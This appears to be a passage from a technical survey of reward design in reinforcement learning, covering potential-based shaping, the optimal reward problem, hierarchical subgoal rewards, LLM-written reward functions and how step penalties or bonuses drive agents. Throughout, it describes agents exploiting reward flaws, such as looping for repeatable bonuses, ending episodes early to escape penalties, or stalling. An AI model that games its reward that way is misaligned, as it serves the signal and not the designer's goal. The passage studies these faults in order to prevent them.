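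Many programs store past steps and train on them again later, which can cause arrivals and departures to be calculated with different scores. Suppose the score of the key room has risen from 1 to 2. If the program uses the new score for arrivals but the old one for departures, each visit adds 0.9 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to the agent's reward, so it can again gain reward by repeatedly entering and leaving the room. Recalculating both numbers with the same scores removes that gain, although the agent then faces a slightly different learning problem after every update.

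*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the 2012 result to justify using a model that interprets images and text to update a potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma is more cautious about potentials that depend on the learner itself, such as its current policy or stored experience. The guarantee then covers a much larger process that includes the learner, and Bahrpeyma argues that applying it to the original task requires further proof.

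### Advice that does not come as a potential

People find it easier to say "going right is good here" than to score every state. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for turning any such advice into a potential. Their program treats the advice as a reward, reverses its sign and learns the resulting values as a potential over states and actions. Once the program has learned this potential, it satisfies

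γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice for taking a in s.

So the shaping reward ends up equal to the raw advice. If this were always safe, any reward at all would be safe.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in Harutyunyan and colleagues' method. A potential that depends on the action can lower the values of actions in the same state by different amounts, so the agent has to add the potential back before choosing. Harutyunyan and colleagues added back its initial value, which was zero, instead of its current value.

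The test used a grid of four squares, with a reward of 1 at the goal and bad advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. With the 2015 method, the agent never settled on the best policy, even when it explored more. The problem had not shown up in the original experiments because they used only good advice.

The corrected method found the best policy despite bad advice, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that positive advice makes the potential increasingly negative. The agent adds back the latest, most negative value, which discourages the actions the advice favours.

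### Rewards that fade out

Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the task's reward unchanged and gradually phases out the advice. The agent learns one set of values from the task and another from the advice. It chooses actions by adding the two, with a weight on the advice that starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode. Once the weight reaches 0, the advice no longer directly affects the agent's choices.

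An agent using PIES found the best policy on the small grid despite bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unaided agent on a 20-by-20 grid and when balancing a pole on a cart. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose how quickly to fade the advice based on whether it was good. On the small grid, its weight reached zero after about 5 episodes for bad advice and about 50 for good. A designer who does not know whether the advice is good cannot make that choice in advance.

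A fading bonus protects the best policy less well than a potential-based one, which never changes the best policy and can stay in place throughout training. While it lasts, a fading bonus can pull the agent towards a different policy, and the agent then needs enough training to recover. The agent must also keep exploring, or it may never discover what it missed while following the bonus.

Other rewards fade without a set schedule. A novelty bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, usually shrinks as those states become familiar. Bahrpeyma also describes a 2025 result by Lidayan and colleagues for potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. If such a potential only rises during training and has an upper limit, its increases eventually become too small to matter, and the agent's policy gets arbitrarily close to the best one.

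### Bonuses in long games

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PIES and two potential-based methods on Montezuma's Revenge, where agents rarely find any points without a novelty bonus. All three preserve the best policies in theory, but none did better than an agent that used the novelty bonus without any safeguard.

One potential-based method lets the agent keep its bonuses until the last step of the episode, then deducts them all. The deduction has to be larger than the bonuses because it comes later and is discounted more. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 requires a deduction of about 152 if the episode ends 500 steps later. Deductions that large probably make learning harder, even though they leave the best policy unchanged.

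Forbes and colleagues therefore proposed a method that does not require the bonuses to cancel, so the total bonus can depend on what the agent does. The method checks that, with each bonus added, actions that were best without bonuses remain equally good and worse actions remain worse. If a bonus would break either condition, the method adjusts it just enough to prevent this. Forbes and colleagues report that this method did beat the plain novelty bonus on Montezuma's Revenge.

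This does not contradict the 1999 theorem. A shaping reward fixed in advance must leave the best policy unchanged even in environments the designer knows nothing about, whereas this method adapts the bonus to each environment. Adapting it perfectly would require the true values of states and actions, which is also the problem with the ideal potential, so in practice the method uses the agent's own estimates. Bahrpeyma notes that the guarantee also assumes training ends in a stable policy.

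### The best policy and the policy the agent learns

The theorem concerns the best policy given unlimited training, and an agent with less training may end up far from it. A bad potential has the same effect as giving the agent wrong starting estimates, which it then has to unlearn. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) acknowledges that this can slow learning without limit. The paper proposes using a language model to supply the potentials, but its pilot experiment ran without the shaping, so it provides no evidence on whether they speed up learning.

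Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the choice of potential matters. Their agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through a single gap in a line of lava. Touching the lava ended the episode with no reward. The agent could see only a small area around itself and had no memory. It trained for three million steps with PPO, a standard algorithm.

One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring the lava, and another used the length of the shortest safe path. A third group of agents received a plain bonus for getting closer in a straight line, with no charge for moving away again. Each condition had ten runs. With a view of seven by seven squares, the results were:

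| Extra reward | Average success rate over training | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% | 0 | 28.9% |
| Plain bonus | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |

The shortest-path potential helped because the unaided agent mainly struggled to find the gap. The evidence that it helped was borderline with this view but clearer with a view of five by five squares. The difference between the straight-line potential and no shaping could easily be chance. The plain bonus produced the familiar loops.

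The extra deaths occurred because lava, as a terminal state, had to have a potential of 0. Both potentials ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earned about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the reward at the goal makes survival worthwhile. An agent that has rarely reached the goal has had little chance to learn this.

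Negative potentials also reward an agent for standing still. With γ = 0.99, the agent gains 0.01 for each step it stays in a state with a potential of −1 and loses 0.01 for each step it stays in a state with a potential of 1. Adding a constant to every non-terminal potential can therefore turn a small reward for idling into a small penalty. In theory this hardly matters, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which such a shift noticeably improved learning.

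Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a shift of this kind on an easier task, with a wall in place of the lava. With the smaller view, every agent without shaping learned the task, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential looped until time ran out and never learned it. The reward for idling seemed to be the cause, because in the failed runs an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. But two of ten runs still failed after the shift turned that reward into a penalty. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that an agent with such a small view may be unable to learn the shaped values, since the potential depends on a position it cannot see, but they have not tested this.

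## Can a reward that differs from the designer's goal serve that goal better?

Policy-invariant shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but an agent with little training, memory or foresight may never find that policy. Such an agent can serve the designer's goal better when its reward differs from that goal, even if the same reward would mislead a more capable agent.

The four rooms give an example. As before, the exit earns 5, γ is 0.9, and the designer may add a bonus of 1 for every entry to the key room. This time the agent knows the building but plans only a few steps ahead. After each step it plans again, and it picks at random between moves that look equally good. A move left from the start room leaves it where it is. The average number of steps it needs to get out is:

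| Steps the agent plans ahead | No bonus | Bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 or more | 3 | never leaves |

An agent that plans two steps ahead cannot plan a route from the start room to the exit, so without the bonus it wastes moves in the start room. The bonus leads it into the key room, where the exit is close enough to plan for.

An agent that plans three steps ahead doesn't need the bonus, and the bonus traps it. Each time it returns to the hall, a detour to the key room is worth slightly more than leaving at once, so the agent goes back.

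### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the choice of reward as a search problem, now known as the optimal reward problem. The designer starts with a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments and a fitness function F, which scores a whole lifetime by what the designer wants. For each candidate r, the agent learns in a sampled environment with r as its reward. This produces a history h of everything that happened, and the designer computes F(h). The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average score:

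r* = argmax E[F(h)], taken over all candidates r.

The agent never receives F itself. Because F covers the agent's whole lifetime, including the time spent learning, a reward that produces good behaviour early can score higher on F than one that produces slightly better behaviour late.

In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stopped its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to its fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step. The agent used Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of each action in each state.

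Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which set a reward for every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row mattered most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04 on every step until the agent drinks. An automatic search produced this anxiety-like signal.

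Some reward functions that penalised thirst beat the best one that did not. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value gave an advantage. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much more of the time, but rewarded this so heavily that it ate too seldom.

The best reward function that rewarded only eating did very poorly within the agent's lifetime. Such a reward would still be enough in principle, since Q-learning eventually discovers that water makes eating possible.

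In another experiment, the food was in boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared during the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its fitness.

The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. With this reward, the agent learned to open boxes during the first half of its life and collected food at an almost steady rate once food appeared. With the best reward based on fitness alone, the agent only began learning to open boxes at step 10,000.

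### Poor memory and faulty models

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) applied the same kind of search to agents with other limits. The agent was a simulated bird on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designer's goal was for the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

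In one experiment, the bird could not see a worm until it stood on it, and it could not remember which corridors it had already checked. The candidate rewards combined a reward for eating with a reward for novelty. The novelty term was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action on the same square. The results were:

| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
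| Reward for eating only | 0.01 |
| Best reward found | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of the places it has checked | 115.3 |

The best reward weighted eating at 0.147 and novelty at 0.989. The bird therefore got less reward for eating a worm than for an action it hadn't taken for a while, yet it ate 12 times as many worms as a bird that moved at random.

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than random. A new worm never appears where the last one was, but this bird could not tell which places it had just found empty. It probably kept going back to the same corridor.

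In another experiment, the bird could not tell apart the two squares of a dark room in the middle of the grid. Its model of the world wrongly predicted that it would sometimes enter on one side and come out on the other. Rewarded only for eating, it went in and out on the same side and ate about 14 worms per 1,000 steps.

The best reward included a large penalty for being where the model's recent predictions had been wrong. It also included a small bonus for actions the bird had rarely tried, so that it would build a model. With this reward, the bird walked around the outside of the room and ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps, almost as many as the best route there allows. The same reward raised the count from about 34 to 78 on a grid where a fan blew the bird away from the worm.

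Sorg and colleagues mostly compared the new rewards with the designer's reward in an agent whose other settings stayed fixed, so tuning those settings might have achieved some of the same gain. But they did vary one setting, the level of detail in the agent's value estimates, in a standard control task where the agent swings a two-part arm until its tip rises above a line. Rewarding the agent for the height of the tip helped at every level of detail except the coarsest, and it often helped more than adding detail did.

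### Why the advantage shrinks

An agent with no limits, rewarded according to the designer's goal, already chooses the behaviour that best serves that goal, so a different reward cannot improve on it. Sorg and colleagues therefore expect the benefit of a different reward to disappear as the agent's limits are lifted.

The test used a bird that could see the worm but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. A bird that planned zero steps ahead moved at random whatever its reward. One that planned eight or more could always find a route to the worm, so the reward for eating was already the best possible. For birds that planned between one and seven steps ahead, the novelty term helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two more steps.

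Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at each planning depth. A designer who improves the agent but keeps the old reward may do harm. In the four-rooms example, the bonus that helps an agent planning two steps ahead traps one planning three steps ahead.

Singh and colleagues model this kind of design on evolution. Reproductive success is the fitness function, natural selection searches for reward functions, and each animal learns from the rewards it was born with. This usefully divides the work between the search and the agent's own learning. In the hunger and thirst experiment, drinking helped in every environment, so the search built a reward for it into the agent. The location of the water varied, so each agent had to learn it and store it as value.

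Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) add in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that evolved rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to reproductive success. Eating contributes fairly directly and exploring much less so, but both can be rewarding from birth.

Copying evolution takes a lot of computation because the designer has to simulate many lifetimes for each candidate reward. The designer also needs a reliable score for the final goal. This is feasible on 36 squares, but on a larger task the designer can try only a small fraction of the possible rewards.

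### Paying a lower level to reach subgoals

Designers can also divide an agent into levels, so that no single level has to learn the whole task in detail. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1993) did this for a maze, splitting it into quarters, then splitting each quarter again, and so on down to single squares. Each area has a "manager", a small learning program that can order the level below to move to a neighbouring area or to search for the goal within the current one. Only the lowest level moves the agent directly.

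Each level gets its reward from the level above, under a rule Dayan and Hinton call reward hiding. A manager rewards the level below for carrying out its order, even if the order was a mistake. If the lower level fails to carry out the order but happens to achieve the manager's own goal, it gets no reward.

Reward hiding lets the lower levels learn long before the agent first reaches the goal. They can become good at moving between areas while the managers are still giving poor orders. A manager updates its estimates only when the levels below have obeyed, so it does not credit an order for an accidental result.

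In a 32-by-32 maze, the layered agent started more slowly than ordinary Q-learning because it wasted many moves on impossible or useless orders, but it later learned much faster. The same pattern appeared when Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, since the agent had to unlearn the old location but already knew how to get around. They advise caution about these results because they had made little effort to tune the learning settings. They also point out that the lower levels must learn to carry out every order a manager might give, including useless ones.

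### The nearer door

Under reward hiding, the lower level's reward does not depend on what happens after it completes its subgoal. The lower level may therefore complete the subgoal in a way that makes the rest of the task harder.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2000) illustrates this with a robot that has to reach a goal in the next room. Every move gives a reward of −1. Two doors connect the rooms, and the robot's current subtask is to leave the room by either of them. After leaving, it is 2 moves from the goal if it used the upper door and 6 if it used the lower one.

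Suppose the robot needs 4 moves to get through the upper door and 2 to get through the lower one. Going through the lower door completes the subtask sooner, but the whole journey then takes 8 moves instead of 6.

Dietterich calls a policy recursively optimal if it does each subtask as well as possible, ignoring what comes afterwards. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward on the whole task of any policy that the division into subtasks allows. Taking the lower door is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal.

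The designer can fix this by adding the right penalty at each door. With an extra −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one, the robot earns −6 on the subtask through the upper door and −8 through the lower, so it takes the upper door. Each penalty equals the value of the position just outside that door. As with the ideal potential, the designer has to know these values in advance.

Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin (1995) that starts with guesses for these values, learns a policy, corrects the guesses and repeats. It arrives at a hierarchically optimal policy, but the relearning may take as long as solving the task without dividing it.

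*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes another option, which is to include the relevant information in the subtask. If the robot knows its destination while leaving the room, it can learn which door suits each destination. But it then has more to learn than if it left the room the same way on every journey.

In his own experiments, Dietterich used much cruder numbers. He gave no extra reward or penalty for ending a subtask in a desired state, and a large penalty, such as −100, for ending it anywhere else. This worked very well, but he found it easy to make mistakes in defining the desired states.

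Suppose the robot can move back into the first room, and the designer counts the subtask in the second room as complete when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. Most squares are nearer to a door than to the goal. The robot therefore leaves the second room to complete one subtask, comes back to complete the other, and never reaches the goal.

### Rewards written by a language model

Dietterich's subgoals and penalties came from a programmer. Dayan and Hinton suggested that managers could instead use states they had already seen as goals for the level below. In some later systems, the higher level learns which subgoals to set. Language models can also write a reward function from a description of the task.

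*When LLM Reward Design Fails* tests this on nine grid tasks and four simulated robot tasks. In the main experiments, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a short program that added bonuses and penalties to the task's own reward. A separate agent then trained on this combined reward with PPO, for 3,000 episodes on the grid tasks.

Haiku wrote the reward function once in one condition and could revise it up to three times in another. Before each revision, an agent trained on the current version for 500 episodes. Haiku then received the agent's success rate, its average reward and a warning if these numbers suggested a known type of fault.

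This is a very small version of the search by Singh and colleagues. It also proposes a reward, lets an agent learn from it and scores the agent by the designer's goal, but it tries at most four candidates. The average success rates over ten runs on five of the grid tasks were:

| Task | No added reward | Written once | Revised | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (key, door, exit) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
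| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup (key, door, box) | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The added rewards helped most on tasks that had clear subgoals and that agents rarely solved without those rewards. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with only the task's own reward. Extra training does not explain the gains, since agents without added rewards reached only 4.7% on DoorKey and 12.9% on KeyCorridor with 4,500 episodes.

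Success on DoorKey averaged 58.3% but varied widely between reward functions. When five agents trained on each of five functions, the choice of function accounted for about 96% of the variation in success, though with so few functions the true figure could be as low as 66%.

### One-time and repeated bonuses

One of the most damaging faults was a reward that the agent could collect on every step, which the paper calls reward flooding. One reward function for DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.02 on every step of a long episode adds up to almost 2, while a one-time bonus of 0.02 adds at most 0.02.

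Haiku could avoid this because its programs could keep track of what had already happened in the episode. In one run on DoorKey, the first version of its program gave a one-time reward of 0.2 for picking up the key and another of 0.25 for opening the door. But it also added 0.01 for every step the agent held the key, which could add up to almost 1, about five times the reward for picking it up. The agent succeeded in 29% of the 500 test episodes.

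Haiku's next version replaced the repeated reward with one for getting further across the grid than before. The test success rate rose to 67%, then to 78% after another revision that raised the one-time bonuses to 0.5. An agent trained in full on the final version succeeded 99% of the time.

Each revision changed several things at once, so this run does not show how much removing the repeated bonus helped the agent. The paper includes no experiment that changes only whether a bonus repeats. The case for one-time bonuses therefore rests mainly on arithmetic showing that they limit the reward an agent can get by going in circles. A one-time bonus can still reward a pointless detour.

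The other common fault was misunderstanding the task's programming interface, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. These errors disappeared when the prompt described the interface completely. The bonuses also occasionally seemed too small to guide the agent.

### What the revisions added

Retrying alone did not explain Haiku's improvement. When Haiku received only the scores and a request for a better function, agents reached 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a general list of common faults, without a specific warning about the current function, raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%.

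In a stricter test, Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each received the list of faults to avoid and the full description of the interface before their first attempt at writing rewards for DoorKey and KeyCorridor. Revising the rewards produced no statistically reliable gain in any of the six cases. The average on KeyCorridor rose from 84.2% to 99.9% with Opus 5 and fell from 52.1% to 46.5% with Haiku. Much of the original improvement may therefore have come from telling the model which faults to avoid.

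The automatic warnings were sometimes wrong. One reported possible reward hacking (collecting reward without doing the task) whenever average reward was high and the success rate was low. The simulated running and hopping tasks had no definition of success, so the program always recorded a success rate of zero. The warning appeared after every test, and Haiku responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

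On the hopping task, agents trained with these revised rewards achieved an average return of 525, while agents trained on the task's own reward for the same total number of episodes reached 882. Replacing the faulty warning did not raise the return on this task, and longer training helped far more than any change to the reward.

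## What does a penalty do that a bonus does not?

A designer who wants an agent to finish a task can reward it for finishing or penalize it for every step until it does. With suitable reward and penalty values, the two designs have the same best policy. But they differ in how the agent searches before its first success, and in what it does if it can end the episode without finishing the task.

Suppose a designer subtracts 1 from every reward in a task that never ends. With γ = 0.99, every return falls by 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The agent loses this amount whatever it does, so the best policy stays the same.

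If the task can end, the agent can avoid part of the penalty by ending it early. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, without discounting, and the exit is 15 steps away. A pit next to the agent ends the episode with a total penalty of 10. Walking to the exit brings a total penalty of 15, so the agent jumps into the pit unless the exit gives a reward of more than 5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the 15 step penalties add up to only 7.9, so the agent walks to the exit even if it gives no reward. With γ = 0.99, they add up to 14.0, so the agent jumps into the pit if the exit gives no reward.

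If each step gives a reward of 1 instead, the agent has a reason to stall. With γ = 0.99, staying in the building forever is worth 100, so the agent will not leave unless the reward for exiting is more than that.

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the end of an episode as a state that leads only to itself, with a reward of 0 each time. Subtracting 1 from the reward for each step of the episode leaves these zeros unchanged. If the designer subtracted 1 from them too, jumping into the pit would no longer stop the losses, and the agent would behave as it did before the subtraction.

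### Rewards that make an agent quit or stall

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent neither observes nor does anything, and prove that the agent treats death as a reward of 0 forever. The agent therefore avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death if its rewards are never negative, but takes such an action whenever it can if they are all negative. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is enough to reverse its behaviour. No computer could run this agent, and Martin and colleagues caution that real agents may behave differently.

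Real agents have shown both tendencies in imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert. In one common method, a second program estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent earns more when D is higher. Some versions use the reward −log(1 − D), which is always positive, while others use log D, which is always negative. Both rank actions in the same order.

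Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) show in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* why a bonus can fail. Suppose each correct action earns R and each wrong one earns 0. An agent one step from the goal can finish and earn R once, or alternate between wrong and right actions forever. With discount factor γ, alternating is worth γR/(1 − γ²), which exceeds R when γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.99, it is worth about 50 times as much as finishing.

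In Jena and colleagues' tests on small grid tasks, agents with positive rewards failed to complete the task. Agents with negative rewards learned the simpler tasks even when the researchers fixed D at 0.5. The reward was then about −0.69 on every step and contained no information about the expert, so the agents learned the task only because finishing it stopped the penalty.

This no longer worked when the agent could also end the episode by failing. In one task, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode whether or not the red one was already open. Agents with negative rewards learned poor policies in such tasks. Jena and colleagues did better with log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for actions that look like the expert's and negative for others, although they averaged only three runs per condition.

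A wrong baseline can also make a learning method look better than it is. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, includes a task in which the agent can move between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Each step earns a reward of 1 in one version and −1 in the other. A method biased towards ending episodes does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version. A researcher who tried only the −1 version might mistake this bias for learning.

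Simulated walking tasks usually end the episode when the robot falls. If the penalty for effort exceeds the reward for progress, the robot gets the highest total reward by falling at once. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows this with a balancing pendulum, where combining negative rewards with ending episodes early creates a new, false optimum. Many walking benchmarks add an "alive bonus" for each step the robot stays up, as does the hopping task in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*.

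The right sign for the reward therefore depends on whether the end of an episode usually means success or failure. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses negative rewards for a landing task because ending the episode generally means success. It uses positive rewards for two fixed-length tasks, where the agent cannot affect when the episode ends, simply on the grounds that they are easier to interpret.

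A program that learns rewards from human comparisons may be unable to learn the right baseline. Adding a constant to every reward changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so a person's choice between them gives no information about the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that this arbitrary constant can then determine whether the agent tries to end the episode. One solution it gives is to add an endless series of steps that earn 0 to the end of every episode, and to include those steps in the learning.

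The problem also occurs in medicine. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) describes a reward based on a patient's ventilator-free days. When the designers gave this reward only at the end, a large weight made the short-term rewards irrelevant. With a smaller weight, the agent did not connect the reward to early decisions unless γ was high, and a high γ made its estimates noisier.

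They could give the reward at every step because it shrinks to zero as treatment approaches its maximum length, which they say avoids the usual incentive to prolong the episode. However, if the reward shrinks linearly, its undiscounted total over a treatment of length L is proportional to L(M − L), where M is the maximum length. This total is largest when L is half of M, so the agent would still gain by prolonging treatments shorter than that.

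### How a cost on every step drives search

In the task that requires 20 correct choices in a row, an agent rewarded only at the goal needs about two million steps on average to reach it. Koenig and Simmons (1993) showed in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that penalizing the agent for each action can greatly shorten the search without changing the learning method.

Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with all its estimates at zero, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and breaks ties at random. If only the goal earns a reward, the estimates do not change before the first success, so the agent keeps no record of which actions it has tried.

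With a penalty of 1 per action, the agent's estimate for the first action it tries in a state drops to −1, while the estimates for untried actions stay at 0. On its next visit, the agent takes an untried action. Because each estimate includes the best estimate at the next state, low estimates also spread back from places the agent has explored thoroughly. Actions that lead to unexplored places then have higher estimates, so the agent takes them.

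The effect on the 20-choice task is large. Without discounting, the estimate for an action can't fall below minus the number of steps needed to reach the goal by taking that action and then the shortest route. These step counts add up to 630 over the 40 possible actions. Each step of the search uses up one unit of this total, except for at most 20 extra steps at the start. The agent therefore reaches the goal within 650 steps, however unlucky its choices.

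*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) shows that if every action carries a penalty, the number of steps an agent takes to first reach the goal grows at most with the cube of the number of states, and grows that fast in the worst tasks. The number can grow exponentially if the agent instead receives only a reward at the goal.

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) gives the bound as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. This is also cubic in the number of states if the number of actions grows in proportion to it.

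These bounds assume that each action always has the same result, that the goal stays within reach and that each update completely replaces the old estimate. They apply to the number of steps to the first success, and the agent may need many more to learn the shortest route. When results vary by chance, a few unlucky outcomes can make a good action look so bad that the agent never tries it again. Koenig left the analysis of ordinary Q-learning in such tasks to future work.

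The number of states matters too. The 20-choice task has only 20 states besides the goal because every mistake leads back to the start. If each sequence of choices led somewhere new, there would be over a million states, and the agent might have to search most of them even with the penalty. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) adds that the agent can search faster if it learns a model of what its actions do or already knows something about the layout.

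The agent does not need a penalty to search this way. Koenig proves the same cubic bound for a reward of 1 at the goal if every estimate starts at 1. These starting estimates are optimistic, and the agent lowers the estimate for an action when that action does not lead straight to the goal.

A penalty can even discourage search if the starting estimates are too low. Suppose γ = 0.9 and all estimates start at −100. After the agent tries an action with a penalty of 1, its estimate for that action rises to −1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −91. This is higher than the estimates for the untried actions, so the agent repeats the action. A bonus of 1 for every step has the same effect when the estimates start at zero.

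Sowerby and colleagues tested the result on a chain of 60 states with the goal at one end and γ = 0.95. Agents that received −1 per step learned faster than agents that received +1 at the goal. Adding the goal reward to the step penalty made little further difference.

Sowerby and colleagues also tried making the cost smaller at subgoals, which they placed every three states along the chain. When every subgoal cost 0.7 instead of 1, agents learned more slowly than with no subgoals. Agents learned much faster when the subgoal rewards rose gradually towards the goal. In a version with a different reward for every state, the researchers' program kept all the intermediate rewards negative, which they explain stopped the agent from finding those rewards more attractive than the goal.

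### A penalty that lasts until a subgoal is done

Other penalties stop at a subgoal, as with the agent that pays until it picks up the key. The effect of such a standing alarm follows from a short calculation. Suppose the agent pays c on each of T steps and completes the subgoal on the next one. Its discounted total is

−c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = −c/(1 − γ) + γᵀ · c/(1 − γ).

The first term on the right does not depend on what the agent does. The second is the return the agent would get from a single bonus of c/(1 − γ) on completing the subgoal. The same policies are therefore best under the alarm and the bonus.

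With a per-step penalty of c = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the equivalent bonus is 100. An agent that completes the subgoal after 10 penalised steps receives a total discounted penalty of about 9.6. The total is about 39.5 after 50 steps, and 100 if the agent never completes the subgoal.

Waiting one more step incurs a penalty of c, whatever the discount factor. But if the alternative is never completing the subgoal, the agent would give up as much as c/(1 − γ) in reward to complete it now. If the designer raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 so that a distant goal counts for more, this maximum rises from 100c to 1,000c. The penalty may then outweigh the final goal, even if it didn't before.

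A potential of 100 while the subgoal is undone and 0 afterwards would give the same penalty of 1 per step, but, as in the key example, a further penalty of 100 on completion would cancel the relief. The alarm has no such final penalty, so it adds a preference for the subgoal beyond what the subgoal contributes to the final goal.

The alarm equals the bonus of 100 plus the shaping reward from that potential. Koenig's reasoning about starting estimates and Wiewiora's equivalence between potentials and starting values imply that an agent under the alarm learns like one that is offered the bonus and starts with an estimate of 100 wherever the subgoal has not been completed. Those optimistic estimates make it search. An agent that is offered the bonus but starts with estimates of zero has the same best policy, but it wanders at random until it first completes the subgoal.

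The same calculation explains a result in Sowerby and colleagues' experiment. The smallest gap in value between the best and second-best actions was about 0.0485 with a penalty for each step and 0.0024 with a reward at the goal. With γ = 0.95, a penalty of 1 per step is equivalent to a reward of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 at the goal, so the gap is about 20 times as large. Multiplying the goal reward by 20 would widen the gap just as much, but the agent would still begin with a random walk.

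An alarm can also be safer than a repeatable bonus if the agent can undo the subgoal. If the alarm restarts whenever the key is on the floor, dropping the key only brings more penalties.

### Other ways to stop the alarm

The alarm is equivalent to the bonus only if the task continues after the agent completes the subgoal and nothing else stops the alarm.

Suppose the episode always ends after 60 steps. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent that completes the subgoal after 50 penalised steps avoids only the last ten penalties. Completion is then worth about 9.6, compared with 100 from the bonus. If the effort needed to finish reduces its reward by 20, the agent leaves the subgoal undone. The penalty gives the agent less reason to finish as the deadline approaches, which is the opposite of what most designers would want.

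Now suppose there is no deadline, but a trapdoor next to the agent ends the episode at a total cost of 10. The agent needs 50 penalised steps before it can complete the subgoal, and completing it also earns 20 from the task. The discounted totals are:

| Signal | Completing the subgoal | Using the trapdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm of 1 per step | −27.4 | −10 |
| One-time bonus of 100 | 72.6 | −10 |
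| Alarm, plus a charge of 100 for ending early | −27.4 | −110 |

The agent with the alarm uses the trapdoor, and the agent with the bonus completes the subgoal. A final penalty of c/(1 − γ) for any ending that leaves the subgoal undone makes the alarm and the bonus equivalent again, because it equals the discounted sum of the penalties the agent would have escaped. The designer has to apply this penalty to every such ending, including any that only the agent discovers.

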